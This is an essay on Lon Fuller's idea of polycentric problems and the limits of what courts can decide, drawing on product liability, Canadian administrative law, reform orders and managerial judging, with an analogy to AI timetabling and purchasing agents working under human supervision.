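Cars were also the natural test of the theory, because people injured in them sue the manufacturers. In *Judicial Review of Manufacturers' Conscious Design Choices*, Henderson (1973) applied the limits of adjudication to lawsuits that challenge manufacturers' deliberate design choices. For example, a driver burned in a rear-end collision may persuade a jury that the fuel tank should have been somewhere else, but moving it could make the car more dangerous in a different kind of crash.

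Henderson argues that to judge sensibly whether an existing design is reasonable, a court has to consider its parts together, much as the designer did, although he grants that answering a yes-or-no question is somewhat easier. He finds the same point in a 1973 decision in which the US Supreme Court upheld Texas's school funding system. As he reads Justice Powell's opinion, the Court could not have judged the system without taking on the planning problem that the Texas authorities had faced.

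American courts nevertheless came to review product designs regularly. According to Owen (2008), in *Design defects*, they seldom heard such claims early in the twentieth century and began to decide them often only in recent decades. Modern product liability law rests on the premise that manufacturers should answer in court for the basic safety of their designs. Henderson himself later recorded the change in a paper with Twerski, *Manufacturers' Liability for Defective Product Designs: The Triumph of Risk-Utility* (2009). Risk-utility is the test by which courts weigh a design's dangers against its benefits and the cost of making it safer.

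Courts do decide product design cases, but they have narrowed the questions, so these cases are less of a problem for Fuller than for anyone who thinks courts simply cannot handle such questions. A plaintiff commonly proposes an alternative design, and the court compares it with the actual one. Henderson accepts that this reduces the difficulty. The two sides can argue about whether a car's fuel tank should have been a foot further forward, rather than about every possible car. Courts also refuse to decide some questions, including whether a whole category of products is too dangerous to sell.

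The comparison may favor the alternative design only because nobody has built it and discovered its faults. Courts hear many design cases and may not decide them well, but these cases show that a polycentric problem can reach a court in a form that people can argue about, provided someone offers a definite alternative. A manufacturer's opponent can hire an engineer to draw one up, while the cellist would have to produce a rival timetable for the whole school.

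### The manager, and where an AI agent stands

Fuller thought problems too polycentric for a court could be solved only by contract or by managerial direction, in which one person has authority to arrange all the parts.

A football coach whose line-up fails on Saturday can change it on Monday without reopening anybody's case. He may ask his players what they think, but he does not owe them a hearing. Fuller thought officials in controlled economies, including the wartime United States, were likely to confuse a job like the coach's with a judge's, because many of the problems they faced did not fit a court's procedures.

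Henderson also thinks that only an individual or a few like-minded people can solve a highly polycentric problem, because the solver has to consider all the connected elements at once. His model is an architect working alone. A large group has to delegate the job, as he says Congress does when it leaves the drafting of bills to individuals and small groups. Individual judges compare well with presidents and their advisers in this respect, though they usually have fewer means of gathering data. Judges have difficulty because they also have to give the litigants a real part in the decision.

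Neither Fuller nor Henderson discusses AI here, so applying their arguments to agents is an inference. An agent with a goal and authority over the parts has the role Fuller gives to the manager. When the school asks its agent for a workable timetable and lets it move classes, the school has chosen managerial direction, even if nobody thought of it that way. Teaching the agent to reason like a judge may improve its understanding of "fair", but it will still be arranging the whole timetable.

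In some ways this suits the agent. It can check a proposed change against every class in the school, which no student arguing about her own lunch hour could do. It also has duties, even though it holds no hearings. If supervisors ought to be impartial and well informed, as Fuller says people expect, so should an agent doing a supervisor's work. It should find out about the orchestra before moving biology, and it should not favour the chemistry teacher merely because he sent the request.

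The inference holds only as far as the agent's authority goes. The school's agent can move every class, but a factory's buying agent controls only its own orders. It cannot rearrange what the supplier has promised to other customers, so it has a manager's task but authority over only part of the web. A single system could be given control of the whole supply chain, but that is a lot of power to grant for punctual deliveries. A coach also usually works for a club that can dismiss him. Fuller's reasons for denying Jones a hearing about his position do not justify leaving the coach unsupervised.

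### Fair procedure or accurate decision?

Fuller's argument might show that courts cannot decide polycentric questions fairly, or that they cannot decide them well. These are different claims. A judge who understood both museums perfectly could make the best possible division of the Timken paintings without listening to anyone. Her decision would be accurate, but it would not be adjudication by Fuller's definition, because the museums had no chance to argue their cases.

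Conversely, a ruling may do more harm than good even when both parties have a full hearing. In another of Fuller's examples, a court finds a railway negligent for not building an underpass at a particular crossing, where a person was injured. Nothing distinguishes that crossing from the others on the line, and building underpasses at all of them might kill more people, through blasting accidents for instance, than relying on warning signs would.

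The five steps lead only to a conclusion about procedure. Fuller claims in the 1962 paper that such problems cannot be solved within a judge's normal "procedural restraints". He allows that a court may have to do its best in an emergency or under a clear constitutional instruction. Dixon makes the related point that Fuller was mainly concerned with what governments should send to courts, and it is not obvious how his analysis applies once a law or treaty has already given a court the job.

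Accuracy matters to the argument because the restraints are supposed to produce informed decisions. People who cannot take part cannot share what they know, and some of it may be hard to learn elsewhere. For example, only the National Gallery could really say how much it would still want the Cézanne once it had the Renoir. So the harm a poor hearing does to a decision depends on how much the decider can find out in other ways.

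AI can therefore weaken the claim about accuracy more easily than the claim about procedure. An agent that can search millions of timetables and already knows who plays in the orchestra may find a better timetable than any hearing would. But this doesn't affect the claim about procedure, because a better search gives the cellist no more say than she had before.

Neither Fuller nor Henderson settles whether the cellist is owed a say. Henderson argues that American courts promise litigants this kind of participation and should keep that promise, but he expressly declines to argue that every legal system must offer it. A school that uses a timetabling agent has usually made no such promise. The argument is therefore most damaging to a company that wants people to accept its agent's decisions as they would accept a court's. If the company claims only that the agent manages the timetable well,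 she can still ask who checks the agent.

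## The case that the difference is only one of degree

Fuller explained why a court should not set the price of aluminium, but he added that almost every problem a court decides has polycentric elements, many of them concealed. He never claimed that disputes and polycentric problems fall into two separate groups. His critics have emphasised this point. If nearly every lawsuit is somewhat polycentric and courts manage anyway, then calling a problem polycentric is not by itself a reason to keep it from a judge, or from an AI agent that reasons like one.

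### The railway underpass

Fuller's example is the railway crossing case, in which a court rules that one crossing needed an underpass. If the company then built underpasses along the whole line, blasting accidents might kill people. Fuller calls the ruling "an inept solution for a polycentric problem", even though it seems only to declare the rights of two parties. His reason is that a suit between one injured person and one railway cannot bring the rest of the line before the court.

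Suppose, using invented numbers, that the line has 200 crossings, that 100 people will die at them over the next fifty years if there are only signs, and that building 200 underpasses would kill 120 workers. The ruling then causes twenty more deaths than it prevents. But it was already a mistake at the first crossing, where an underpass prevents half a death on average and causes six-tenths of one. On these figures the crossings are independent, and a judge who knew the accident statistics could decide about this one without considering the rest. She would go wrong because the injured person is in court and the workers who would die in the blasting are not. The crossings become interdependent if, for example, the railway can afford only thirty underpasses, because they then compete for the money.

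Fuller's example mainly shows a lawsuit hiding its effects on outsiders. This is much more common than a lawsuit hiding parts that depend on each other, and arguments about the prevalence of polycentricity often count both.

Fuller thought courts could absorb some hidden polycentricity if they treated precedents flexibly. In the next crossing case, a court might confine the underpass ruling to crossings where drivers cannot see the train. Fuller accepted that the proper limits of adjudication are narrower for courts that read precedents strictly, because they have less room to adjust. The limit therefore depends on how a court works as well as on the problem. He wrote that the question is when the polycentric elements have become "so significant and predominant" that adjudication has reached its limits, but he did not say how to measure that.

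### If polycentric problems are everywhere

Fuller's analysis became popular with English academics who did not want government administration to become more like a court. In *Fuller's Analysis of Polycentric Disputes and the Limits of Adjudication*, Allison (1994) replied that polycentric disputes are more common, at least in administration, than Fuller or his followers had recognised. If so, either the courts should give up much of their supervision of government or polycentricity does not mark the limit of what courts should decide. In a 2008 article, *The Pervasiveness of Polycentricity*, the legal scholar Jeff King drew attention to tax cases, which judges decide routinely although they can have very wide repercussions.

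South Africa's constitution gives people rights to housing and health care, which sceptics thought too polycentric for courts to enforce. The sceptics contrasted these with civil rights such as privacy, where disputes seemed to involve only two sides. *Confronting the problem of polycentricity in enforcing the socio-economic rights* (Mbazira, 2008) answers that civil rights cases are polycentric too. For example, a ruling on how far the state may intrude on one attorney's privacy may set a precedent for thousands of other attorneys and their clients.

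The example shows that the ruling affects many people, but it may affect them all in the same way. If so, the right answer for one attorney doesn't depend on the right answer for another, and the case is closer to the airline's four thousand refunds than to Mrs Timken's paintings.

A stronger example is a dialysis case that Mbazira discusses. Mr Soobramoney, who had chronic kidney failure and no prospect of recovery, asked the Constitutional Court to order a public hospital to treat him. The hospital kept its machines for patients who could recover. Treating one chronic patient twice a week cost about 60,000 rand a year, and the Court reasoned that it would have to give everyone in his position whatever it gave him. Treating a hundred such patients would cost six million rand a year and require staff to work overtime or extra shifts, and the machines were already wearing out. The patients'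 claims are interdependent in the strict sense, because while one patient is using a machine, no one else can.

The Court heard the case anyway and upheld the hospital's policy. It only had to decide whether the hospital was justified in excluding patients who would not recover, not work out the best use of every machine. This partly supports the critics, because it shows that courts can decide a case with strong polycentric elements when someone else has already made a plan and the judge only has to assess it. Ordering the hospital to treat Mr Soobramoney would have been much harder to do well.

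Stefan Theil goes further than any of these writers. In *Polycentricity – A Fatal Objection to the Adjudication of Environmental Rights?* (2015), he argues that Fuller's objection, if it works, applies to every way of making decisions. Managers, voters and traders also cause unintended effects, affect people who had no say, make assumptions about facts, and force unfamiliar problems into familiar categories. Theil asks why lawyers raise polycentricity against courts in human rights and environmental cases but seldom in tax or private law.

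This is a good reply to critics who say that courts decide polycentric questions badly, because those critics must then show that somebody else would decide them better. It is less effective against Fuller's main argument, which was about whether the people affected can still take part by presenting proofs and arguments. A coach who picks a bad line-up has failed as a coach, but he never promised his players a hearing, as a court does for the parties before it. Theil's partial answer is that other institutions also break their promises of participation. An election is supposed to give everyone a vote, but poor or unpopular groups may be no better represented in a legislature than in a courtroom.

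### Brown, Urgenda and a cautious middle course

Theil's main example is *Brown v. Board of Education*, the 1954 case in which the US Supreme Court held that states could not segregate public schools by race. The case nominally concerned the enrolment of a few named children, but its effects went far beyond them. Even so, hardly anyone now thinks the Court should have left the matter alone. The usual alternatives to a court ruling, bargaining and legislation, had failed these children. Bargaining works poorly between people of very unequal power, and many of the Southern legislatures that might have ended segregation kept Black citizens from registering to vote.

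The case looks less one-sided if we separate the ruling on rights from carrying it out. A court can decide that segregation is unlawful in one town without knowing what will happen in the next. But when pupils are assigned to schools, each child's place affects the places left for others. The Supreme Court treated these as separate stages, and in 1955 it left the second to local school boards, supervised by trial judges, to carry out with "all deliberate speed".

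According to a 2021 book chapter by the legal scholar Kent Roach, reprinted in the First Nations Child and Family Caring Society's *Book of Authorities* (2025), 1.2 per cent of Black children in the South attended public schools with white children in the 1963–64 school year. After Congress legislated, the figure rose to 16.9 per cent in 1966–67 and 91.3 per cent in 1972–73.

*Brown* supports Theil on rights, while the ten years that followed are at least consistent with Fuller's doubts about courts and complicated remedies. But those years are poor evidence that polycentricity caused the failure, because Southern states openly resisted and the Court had chosen to go slowly. Congress may have succeeded because it had more power over the school boards rather than because it was better at assigning pupils.

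Theil's other example was a then-recent case brought by the Urgenda Foundation, a Dutch environmental group, in which the Hague District Court ordered the state to cut greenhouse gas emissions by 25 per cent from their 1990 level by 2020. Cutting emissions is plainly polycentric, because the more a country cuts from traffic, the less it has to cut from power stations. But the court set only the total and left the government to decide how to reach it. Choosing 25 per cent rather than 30 still looks rather like choosing between a three-cent and a four-cent rise in the price of aluminium, so the order reduced the polycentric part of the court's task without removing it.

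Roach (2016), in *Polycentricity and Queue Jumping in Public Law Remedies*, argues that courts can engage cautiously with polycentric problems if they let the parties negotiate and draw on the expertise of the legislature and government. Roach reads Fuller as allowing this, though most recent commentators take Fuller to oppose complex court orders altogether. Fuller wrote in *The Morality of Law* that courts could leave room for political compromise by not making their rulings "too exacting and comprehensive".

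Roach doesn't think courts should take on everything, either. In 2011 the US Supreme Court upheld, by five votes to four, an order that California reduce overcrowding in its prisons. The case had begun with prisoners who were dying for lack of medical care. Roach accepts that judges had to deal with prison health care, even though it was polycentric, but argues that they "took on too much of the polycentric pie" when they moved on to the number of prisoners. The state could bring its prisons down to the required 137.5 per cent of capacity and still provide terrible care, and much of the argument had turned to whether releasing prisoners would endanger the public.

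Prisons are obviously polycentric, but a judge can still decide how many of a prison's interdependent arrangements she has to affect to remedy the wrong before her. Asking how many is a more useful way to think about degree than asking whether prisons are polycentric.

### Courts compared with what?

Theil's argument depends on an older idea in American law called institutional competence, meaning how well a body such as a court, agency, legislature or market suits a given decision compared with the others. Its classic text is *The Legal Process*, a set of teaching materials by the Harvard professors Henry Hart and Albert Sacks. They last revised it in 1958 and never sent it to their publisher, so it circulated in photocopies for decades. According to Sebok's *Reading The Legal Process* (1996), five of the justices then on the US Supreme Court had used it as students.

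The materials consist of fifty-five problems in which the student drafts a lease, advises a legislature or, most often, decides a case. The recurring lesson is that a good lawyer picks the technique that suits the problem, such as a contract for private citizens or an administrative procedure for a public programme. Many readers concluded that each kind of dispute has a kind of institution that naturally fits it. Sebok puts more weight on the book's concern with adjudication, and argues that Hart and Sacks adopted and defended Fuller's account of it.

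When we sort problems in this way, we risk listing the faults of courts and handing a problem to an agency without asking how the agency will cope. Neil Komesar, an American law professor whose work centres on such comparisons, argued in *Imperfect Alternatives* (1994) that we must compare courts with markets and political processes as they really operate. All of them tend to get worse as more people are affected and the issues become more complicated, so we can infer little about who should decide a hard problem from the fact that courts handle it badly.

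If a factory that pollutes the air has one neighbour, the two can probably strike a bargain, and if that fails the neighbour can sue or complain to the council. With ten thousand neighbours, bargaining becomes very expensive. Few of them lose enough to make a lawsuit worthwhile, and the factory may have much more influence with the council than they do. The growth in numbers that makes the court look unsuitable also makes bargaining and complaints to the council less effective.

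Fuller's two alternatives to adjudication, managerial direction and contract, therefore have to pass the same test as the court. A manager with authority over a whole economy can consider all the prices together, which the court cannot, but might still set them very badly. The comparison may well favour the manager, but describing the court alone can't settle it.

### Canada tries it as a test

Most of this debate is about what courts should do in principle, but Canadian judges used polycentricity as part of a legal test. The test determined how closely a court should check decisions by government ministers, labour boards, professional regulators and similar bodies. The strictest standard, correctness, let the court replace the decision with its own. The loosest let it intervene only if the decision was "patently unreasonable", and an ordinary reasonableness standard lay between them. Fluker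 (2020) traces the approach to rulings that followed a 1979 labour case. In those rulings, judges tried to balance their duty to supervise such bodies against the bodies' greater expertise.

In *Pushpanathan*, a 1998 immigration case, the Supreme Court of Canada set out four things to weigh when choosing a standard. Open Casebook's *Substantive Review* reprints the main passages:

- whether the statute restricted review by the courts or gave a right of appeal
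- whether the body knew more than a court about the question
- what the statute, and the particular provision, was meant to achieve
- whether the question was one of law or of fact

The Court considered polycentricity when it examined the statute's purpose. Judges could closely review a body that mainly settled rights between two parties, as a court does, but should defer more to one whose work required "a delicate balancing between different constituencies". The Court quoted a textbook definition of a polycentric issue as one with many "interlocking and interacting interests and considerations". It also cited an earlier opinion that had described an import tribunal's work as "management", which is very close to Fuller's idea of managerial direction.

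*Baker* (1999) shows how the test worked in a later case. An applicant had asked the immigration minister for a humanitarian exemption from the usual rules. The minister's wide discretion suggested that the Court should show restraint, but the "individual rather than polycentric nature of the decision" was among the reasons for closer review. The Court settled on the middle standard.

*Dr. Q* (2003) was about a doctor accused of professional misconduct. The medical regulator's general job was polycentric, since it had to protect the public, set standards for doctors and look after their education, but deciding whether this doctor had misbehaved was much more like an ordinary trial. The Court therefore decided that the statute's purpose called for neither great deference nor exacting scrutiny, and after weighing the other factors it chose the middle standard again.

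These cases give the critics some support. Judges treated polycentricity as a matter of degree, and they seem to have been able to distinguish one applicant's request from a broad balancing of interests. But the word's meaning had drifted from Fuller's. A regulator that weighs public safety against one doctor's livelihood is balancing interests, yet its decision may have no bearing on how it should treat the next doctor. The Court's definition did include interaction, but in practice judges often seem to have looked at how many interests a body had to consider.

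The Supreme Court of Canada replaced the four-factor approach in 2008, although the old factors still had some influence under the new one. It excluded most of them in *Canada v. Vavilov* (2019). Courts now presume that they should ask only whether a decision was reasonable. They apply a stricter standard if the legislature has called for one, for instance by providing an appeal, or if the rule of law requires a final answer from the courts, as it does on constitutional questions.

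The majority abandoned the old approach mainly because they found it too complicated. Administrative Law Matters, in *Selecting the Standard of Review after Vavilov*, reports that they called contextual analysis "unwieldy". Daly, in *The Vavilov Framework I*, counts seven judges for the new framework and two against. Even those two would have dropped the contextual factors, according to a comment in the *Alberta Law Review*, *Canada (Minister of Citizenship and Immigration) v. Vavilov*. Among other things, they objected to the majority's rejection of earlier decisions that had treated expertise as a reason for restraint.

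The judges gave up a test that required courts to weigh several vague factors before they could begin checking the decision. The majority replaced it with respect for the legislature's "institutional design choice". Courts now mostly ask whether the legislature gave a body the job of deciding a problem, rather than whether the problem suited that body. None of the judges had to find that polycentricity was imaginary, or that all problems are equally polycentric, to make this change. Administrative Law Matters describes a later copyright case in which the Supreme Court again used context to decide whether correctness should apply to a new category of questions.

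### What a threshold would have to measure

Fuller's defenders can accept nearly all of this, because a difference of degree may still call for a different procedure once it is large enough. A school caretaker can move one class into an empty room when a teacher asks. Nobody would have him build the whole timetable by answering such requests one at a time, even though no single request makes the job impossible. The Canadian experience suggests that the line is hard to draw, and that it may not be worth having if finding it takes too much effort.

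A better threshold would measure how much decisions depend on each other before counting the people affected. One way to do this is to change the proposed decision slightly and see what else changes. If raising a refund from $40 to $50 only gives every passenger another ten dollars, the airline can go on handling claims one at a time. If moving chemistry from Tuesday to Wednesday brings in different students and a different room, somebody has to look at the whole timetable. A school can sometimes calculate how much it loses by deciding each request separately, and a small loss may be worth accepting for a simpler procedure.

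An argument from polycentricity would also have to be about the specific question in dispute. The regulator in *Dr. Q* had a polycentric job, but the case itself was fairly ordinary. A timetabling agent will often be in the same position. Whether it recorded a student's medical exemption correctly is a question of fact that the student can argue about, and the answer should be properly checked even if the rest of the agent's work is complicated.

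Finally, a polycentric decision should be treated differently when an AI agent makes it than it was in Canadian law. In Canada, a polycentric purpose led judges to hold back, which makes sense if the body they are checking is better placed to decide. It would be strange to check an AI agent less as its decisions have wider effects. A school might reasonably let the agent handle isolated requests by itself, but require it to draw up a complete plan for a person to approve whenever one request starts to move several classes.

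### The agent and its human rivals

Hart, Sacks and Komesar's method can easily be applied to AI, though they were not writing about it. The first step is to ask who would do the job if the agent didn't. At the school this might be a deputy head with a wall chart. She remembers last year's row about lunches and knows the orchestra's conductor, but she can't check each change against six hundred students. Alternatively, the office could grant requests in the order they arrive, or the school could refuse the request and leave chemistry on Friday afternoon.

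Each option has to be judged by how it works in practice. In *Brown*, Black families in the South could have turned to their legislatures only in theory. Likewise, a deputy head who will listen to any student in principle, but is busy with meetings until October, offers the cellist less than the comparison might suggest. The agent should also be judged by how it works in practice. A school could give the deputy head and the agent last year's requests, then compare how many lunches students would lose under each timetable and how many clashes each of them missed.

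It would matter how quickly the deputy head and the agent each get worse as the school grows. With twenty classes, the deputy head may well do better, because she knows things about people that nobody has written down. With two hundred, she will probably fall behind an agent that can search through far more arrangements. If so, Komesar's observation that the alternatives deteriorate together would hold less well for finding a good timetable. It might still hold for listening to the people affected, since two hundred classes produce a lot of objections for either to read.

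The Canadian court's reasoning in *Vavilov* is weaker when a school uses it to argue that choosing the agent settles the matter. A legislature that gives a job to a tribunal answers to voters, many of whom the tribunal's decisions will affect, whereas the cellist did not elect the head teacher. The other customers of a factory's supplier have even less say over the factory's buying agent, and they may not know it exists.

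Producing the better timetable on average would not be enough either, because it also matters how long mistakes last. If the deputy head would have noticed within a week that the cellist never gets lunch, but the agent's mistake would last until Christmas, that should count against the agent.

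## Whether courts have already adapted: reform orders and managerial judging

Chayes described the traditional lawsuit to show how far American federal judges had moved away from it by 1976. In a traditional lawsuit, the judge's part ends once she enters judgment, so she cannot fix problems that her decision causes later. A deputy head who finds that a student never gets lunch can change the timetable the next week, because she is still responsible for it. If federal judges had learned to supervise the effects of their decisions and revise them, Fuller may have described the limits of an old-fashioned court rather than of courts in general.

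### Orders that reform an institution

Chayes called the new kind of case public law litigation. People bring these cases to make a school system, prison, mental hospital or police force obey a statute or the constitution. They are complaining about how the institution runs, so compensating one of them would leave the cause in place, and simply forbidding the wrong may achieve nothing. For example, ordering a hospital superintendent to "cease to deny" patients treatment is no use, because someone has to work out what staff, buildings and money the treatment would require.

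The parties are harder to define than in a suit between one plaintiff and one defendant. *Wyatt v. Stickney*, which led to the restructuring of Alabama's mental hospitals, began with disgruntled employees resisting budget cuts. In a school case in Norwalk, Connecticut, the court grouped Black and Puerto Rican parents together, but they split over a plan that bussed only minority pupils. The evidence changes too, because the judge needs to know more about what would happen under each possible programme than about who did what.

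The remedy is an order known as a decree, which can govern an institution for years. Chayes found that published cases gave little guidance on how judges arrived at these orders, so he suggested a typical sequence:

1. After finding that the institution is breaking the law, the judge asks the parties to agree on a remedy, or asks one of them to draft it. Often this is the defendant, who knows the institution best.
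2. Whoever writes the draft knows that the other side will comment on it and that the judge has to approve it. So the two sides usually start bargaining before the judge sees anything.
3. Both have a reason to agree, because the judge will settle whatever they leave open and may choose something they like less. The plaintiffs also want an order that officials will carry out willingly.
4. If the talks fail, or the agreement neglects people who are absent, the judge joins in or appoints outsiders to help. Court-appointed "masters", for example, drafted the plan to desegregate Boston's schools.
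5. The judge keeps the case open, hears complaints that officials are not complying, and changes the order if necessary.

By this stage, in Chayes's words, the judge is a "policy planner and manager".

Chayes had read Fuller's essay in manuscript, and he thought bargaining between the parties reduced the danger that a court would interfere by mistake with a network of relationships it did not understand. That reply is reasonable, but it concedes much of Fuller's argument. Fuller held that agreement and managerial direction could solve polycentric problems, and a reform order relies on both, since the parties bargain over the plan and officials carry it out. The judge finds that the law requires a change and keeps up the pressure until it happens. This leaves Fuller's account of what a hearing can decide largely intact, but it weakens the practical advice usually drawn from it, which is to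 keep such problems out of court.

Courts had done this kind of work before. Between 1870 and 1933, federal judges reorganised more than a thousand railways through receivers they appointed. Fuller worried that courts do such jobs by drawing on the respect they have earned through ordinary judging, and that doing too many would use it up. Chayes thought courts also had advantages. A judge has to respond to a complaint that a legislature can ignore, and can fit a remedy to one town and adjust it later. The opposing sides have good reason to find facts that might never reach the top of a bureaucracy.

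He also acknowledged the doubts. People may stop regarding a bargained order as law, and a judge with no special training may be bad at predicting how a hospital will respond. If the order costs a lot, the court "has little basis for evaluating competing claims on the public purse". This last doubt is the most serious for polycentric decisions, because new nurses for the hospital compete with roads and schools for public money, and probably nobody in the courtroom represents those interests.

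### The Philadelphia police

In *Rizzo v. Goode*, which Chayes calls a textbook example, several individuals and a broad coalition of community organisations sued Philadelphia officials over police brutality. They presented evidence about more than 40 incidents. In 1973 the trial judge, John Fullam, found violations of constitutional rights that he could not dismiss as "rare or isolated instances".

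Fullam ordered city police officials to draft a procedure for handling citizens' complaints that would meet "generally recognized minimum standards", rather than designing the remedy himself. The plaintiffs and the police department negotiated the procedure, and it went into effect while the city appealed. According to Chayes, it was widely greeted with satisfaction.

In 1976 the US Supreme Court struck down the order. The Court was willing to accept that 19 of the incidents had violated the Constitution, but it said that nobody had linked them to a policy of the senior officials the plaintiffs had sued. It also held that the order interfered too much with the city's control of its affairs. As Chayes reads the opinion, the justices saw only 19 claims by individual victims against individual policemen, each apparently needing its own lawsuit.

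So the Court split a complaint about how a police department supervised its officers into two-sided disputes. Nineteen trials might compensate nineteen people, but no jury would have to ask why complaints to the department led nowhere. Chayes thought that separate suits offered only "illusory redress" for routine police violence, and he expected the decision to give way eventually under the weight of other cases.

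The case is better evidence about procedure than about results. The judge got a definite remedy by making the two sides bargain, but it failed on appeal for reasons unrelated to whether it worked, and Chayes gives no figures on whether violence fell. A complaints procedure is also fairly easy to design, because one set of rules can serve the whole force. Assigning every child in Boston to a school is much closer to Fuller's checkerboard of paintings. Reviewing the wider record, Chayes thought court orders on legislative district boundaries had worked reasonably well, school desegregation was "at best mixed", and some attempts to run state institutions might prove thorough failures.

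### Unsettling an institution without redesigning it

*Destabilization Rights* (Sabel and Simon, 2004) summarises two practical reasons critics gave for the failures. Critics argued that a court's power is too narrow, because a prison's problems depend on many other institutions and the order binds only the parties. They also argued that it is too shallow, because the judge gives orders to senior officials, while prisoners deal with guards she never sees. Congress restricted court orders over prisons in 1996. Some judges gave up on high-profile cases, and Sabel and Simon cite the end of the Boston schools order in 1987. Officially, such orders ended because the courts had achieved all they practicably could, though there was little sign of progress.

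Sabel and Simon nevertheless found that judges were still reforming schools, prisons, mental hospitals, police forces and public housing, increasingly with a different kind of order. Older orders listed what staff had to do in one long document. A prison might have to employ a certain number of doctors and open its clinic at certain hours. Newer orders, which Sabel and Simon call experimentalist, set a result, such as how soon a sick prisoner must see a doctor, and leave the staff to choose how to achieve it. Everyone involved then compares the prison's figures with its own promises and with the record of similar prisons, and revises both the methods and the targets.

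"Destabilization Rights: How Public Law Litigation Succeeds" describes the legal claim behind a reform order as a destabilization right, meaning a right to unsettle a public institution that has persistently failed in its duties and that ordinary politics cannot correct. The court's first intervention matters mainly because it upsets expectations. Once officials can no longer assume that next year will be like this one, they may consider arrangements they would have refused before the lawsuit. The judge then oversees a long case but writes fewer of the rules.

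This approach suits polycentric problems better than a detailed decree does, because nobody has to predict every repercussion. The prison can change its clinic hours, see what else changes, and try again. But interdependence also complicates the choice of what to measure. If the prison got prisoners to the doctor sooner by taking guards away from the exercise yard, anyone who looked only at waiting times would think the order was working.

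Sabel and Simon call their own claims inconclusive and say that their optimism rests on "casual observation". The right they describe is also meant for chronic failure, so one bad timetable would hardly justify it. A school that left the same students without lunch every year and ignored their complaints might qualify.

### Judges who manage ordinary cases

Reform orders are a small part of what courts do. In *Managerial Judges* (1982), the legal scholar Judith Resnik argued that judges had also begun to manage ordinary lawsuits, many of which had few or no polycentric features. In managerial judging, judges steer the preparation and settlement of cases instead of only deciding what the parties bring. Resnik included supervision after trial, as in the prison and school cases, but her most influential criticism was of management before trial.

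In a typical managed case, one judge handles the lawsuit from filing to finish. Gensler (2010), in *Judicial Case Management*, sees this "ownership" as the foundation of the practice, since a judge has little reason to organise a case that will soon be somebody else's. Early on, the judge calls the lawyers to a conference, where she asks what they actually disagree about, sets a trial date, and limits discovery, in which each side can demand documents and testimony from the other. She may also press them to settle, perhaps by hinting at what she thinks the claim is worth. If they refuse, she goes on to rule on their legal arguments and may preside over the trial.

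Resnik's first objection was that judges who manage cases lose their detachment. A judge who spends months in such meetings hears things that no witness has sworn to and no opponent has tested. *Managerial Courts* (Engstrom, Marcus and Setzer, 2026) quotes her warning that this information "has not been filtered by the rules of evidence". She compared the judge's traditional ignorance to a blindfold, which management removes. Fuller's arbitrator had the same difficulty when he learnt during settlement talks that a worker's own union would be glad to see the worker go.

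Another objection was that nobody can easily check what a managing judge does. She makes many of her decisions informally, often in her own office, without a transcript or written reasons. A lawyer can hardly appeal against an informal sign of the judge's disapproval, and if the client settles because of it, there will be no judgment to appeal against.

Resnik also thought management gave judges a stake in speed. Court administrators can count the cases a judge closes much more easily than they can tell whether she closed them justly. Gensler, who is more sympathetic to managerial judging, confirms that the federal courts keep statistics on each judge's cases and that this gives judges a strong incentive to take control of their cases.

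Resnik complained partly about a lack of evidence. At The Lectern's *Justice Liu speaking at Yale conference on "Managerial Judges"* (2022) quotes her remark that no one had assessed whether relying on trial judges for such work was "good, bad, or neutral". She wanted judges to hold back until someone had, but they didn't. In 1983, a year after her article, new federal rules encouraged judges to manage cases before trial and in some respects required them to.

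Defenders of the practice reply that lawyers left to themselves waste time and money. Gensler quotes an official guide's advice that judges who think they are too busy to manage cases are "really too busy ...". Many lawyers seem to agree. In a 1998 study, the Federal Judicial Center, the federal courts' research body, asked lawyers how best to reduce problems with discovery, and their clear choice was more management by judges.

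Engstrom and colleagues offer a more basic defence: somebody has to manage every case. Lawyers did the job before judges took it on, so a passive judge leaves it to the parties, which works badly when a bank with a lawyer faces a tenant without one. This is a good answer to objections to management as such, but a weaker one to the objection that the person who manages the case should not also decide it.

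Molot (2003), in *An Old Judicial Role for a New Litigation Era*, argues that judges can take on new duties as long as the parties still frame the issues and the law still guides the decision. This suggests assessing case management by those two conditions, which Fuller also cared about, more than by how active the judge is. A judge can end a case before trial by summary judgment, for instance, where one side argues that the facts leave nothing to try and the judge applies a known legal standard. She can also end it through an informal settlement conference, which she starts and conducts largely as she likes. Only summary judgment meets both conditions.

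### What happened when researchers measured it

In 1977 the Federal Judicial Center claimed, in a passage that Apple quotes, that early control by a judge reduced cost and delay. In 1990 Congress passed the Civil Justice Reform Act, which required ten federal district courts to adopt management principles. These included fitting the amount of management to the case, having judges step in early, limiting discovery, and sending suitable cases to mediation or a similar process. The Act also provided for an independent evaluation, which the research organisation RAND carried out.

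In *Just, Speedy, and Inexpensive?*, Kakalik, Dunworth and colleagues (1996) compared the ten pilot courts with ten others that did not have to adopt the principles. The twenty courts together had about a third of all federal judges and case filings. The team followed a random sample of more than 12,000 cases until they ended. They also collected judges' time sheets and surveyed judges, about 10,000 lawyers and about 5,000 litigants.

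The programme had little effect on time, cost, satisfaction or views of fairness, probably because very little changed in the courts. Six of the ten pilot courts planned to sort cases into tracks, such as standard and complex, but only one did so for a substantial number of cases. Judges spent as much time on civil cases as before, and overwhelmingly said that they managed them no differently. The result is therefore better evidence of how hard it is to change judges' habits by statute than of whether management works.

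To study management itself, Kakalik and colleagues used the large differences that already existed among judges. These are their main estimates:

| Practice | Time until the case ended | Lawyers' work or costs |
|---|---|---|
| The judge began managing within six months | about 1.5 months shorter | 95 hours, against 60 in other cases |
| The judge cut the time for discovery from six months to four | about 1.5 months shorter | 17 fewer hours |
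| Early management, an early trial date and shorter discovery together | 4 to 5 months shorter, or about 30% | no significant change in costs |

The 30 per cent figure applies to cases that lasted at least nine months. Early management on its own made cases quicker but more expensive, which contradicts the 1977 claim. Lawyers did much the same work in less time and had extra meetings and documents to prepare for the judge. Some began discovery to meet a deadline in cases that might otherwise have settled first. Shorter discovery reduced their work, so the researchers expected the full package to leave costs about the same. The separate figures for hours do not cancel exactly, and "no significant change" could still mean a modest rise or fall.

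These practices were not assigned to cases at random, so judges may have stepped in early where they expected trouble. The researchers adjusted for differences between cases, but such adjustments are never perfect. The researchers warned that their estimates were an upper bound on what other courts could expect. According to Gensler, a later RAND analysis concluded that early management raises costs at first but pays off if the court requires a plan and follows through on it.

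The evaluation answers Resnik only in part. Lawyers found managed cases no less fair, which is some evidence in favor of management. But lawyers cannot object to private conversations they never learn about, and their opinions are a poor guide to whether the outcome was right. The researchers measured speed, cost and the views of people in the case, so they could not tell how management affected outsiders.

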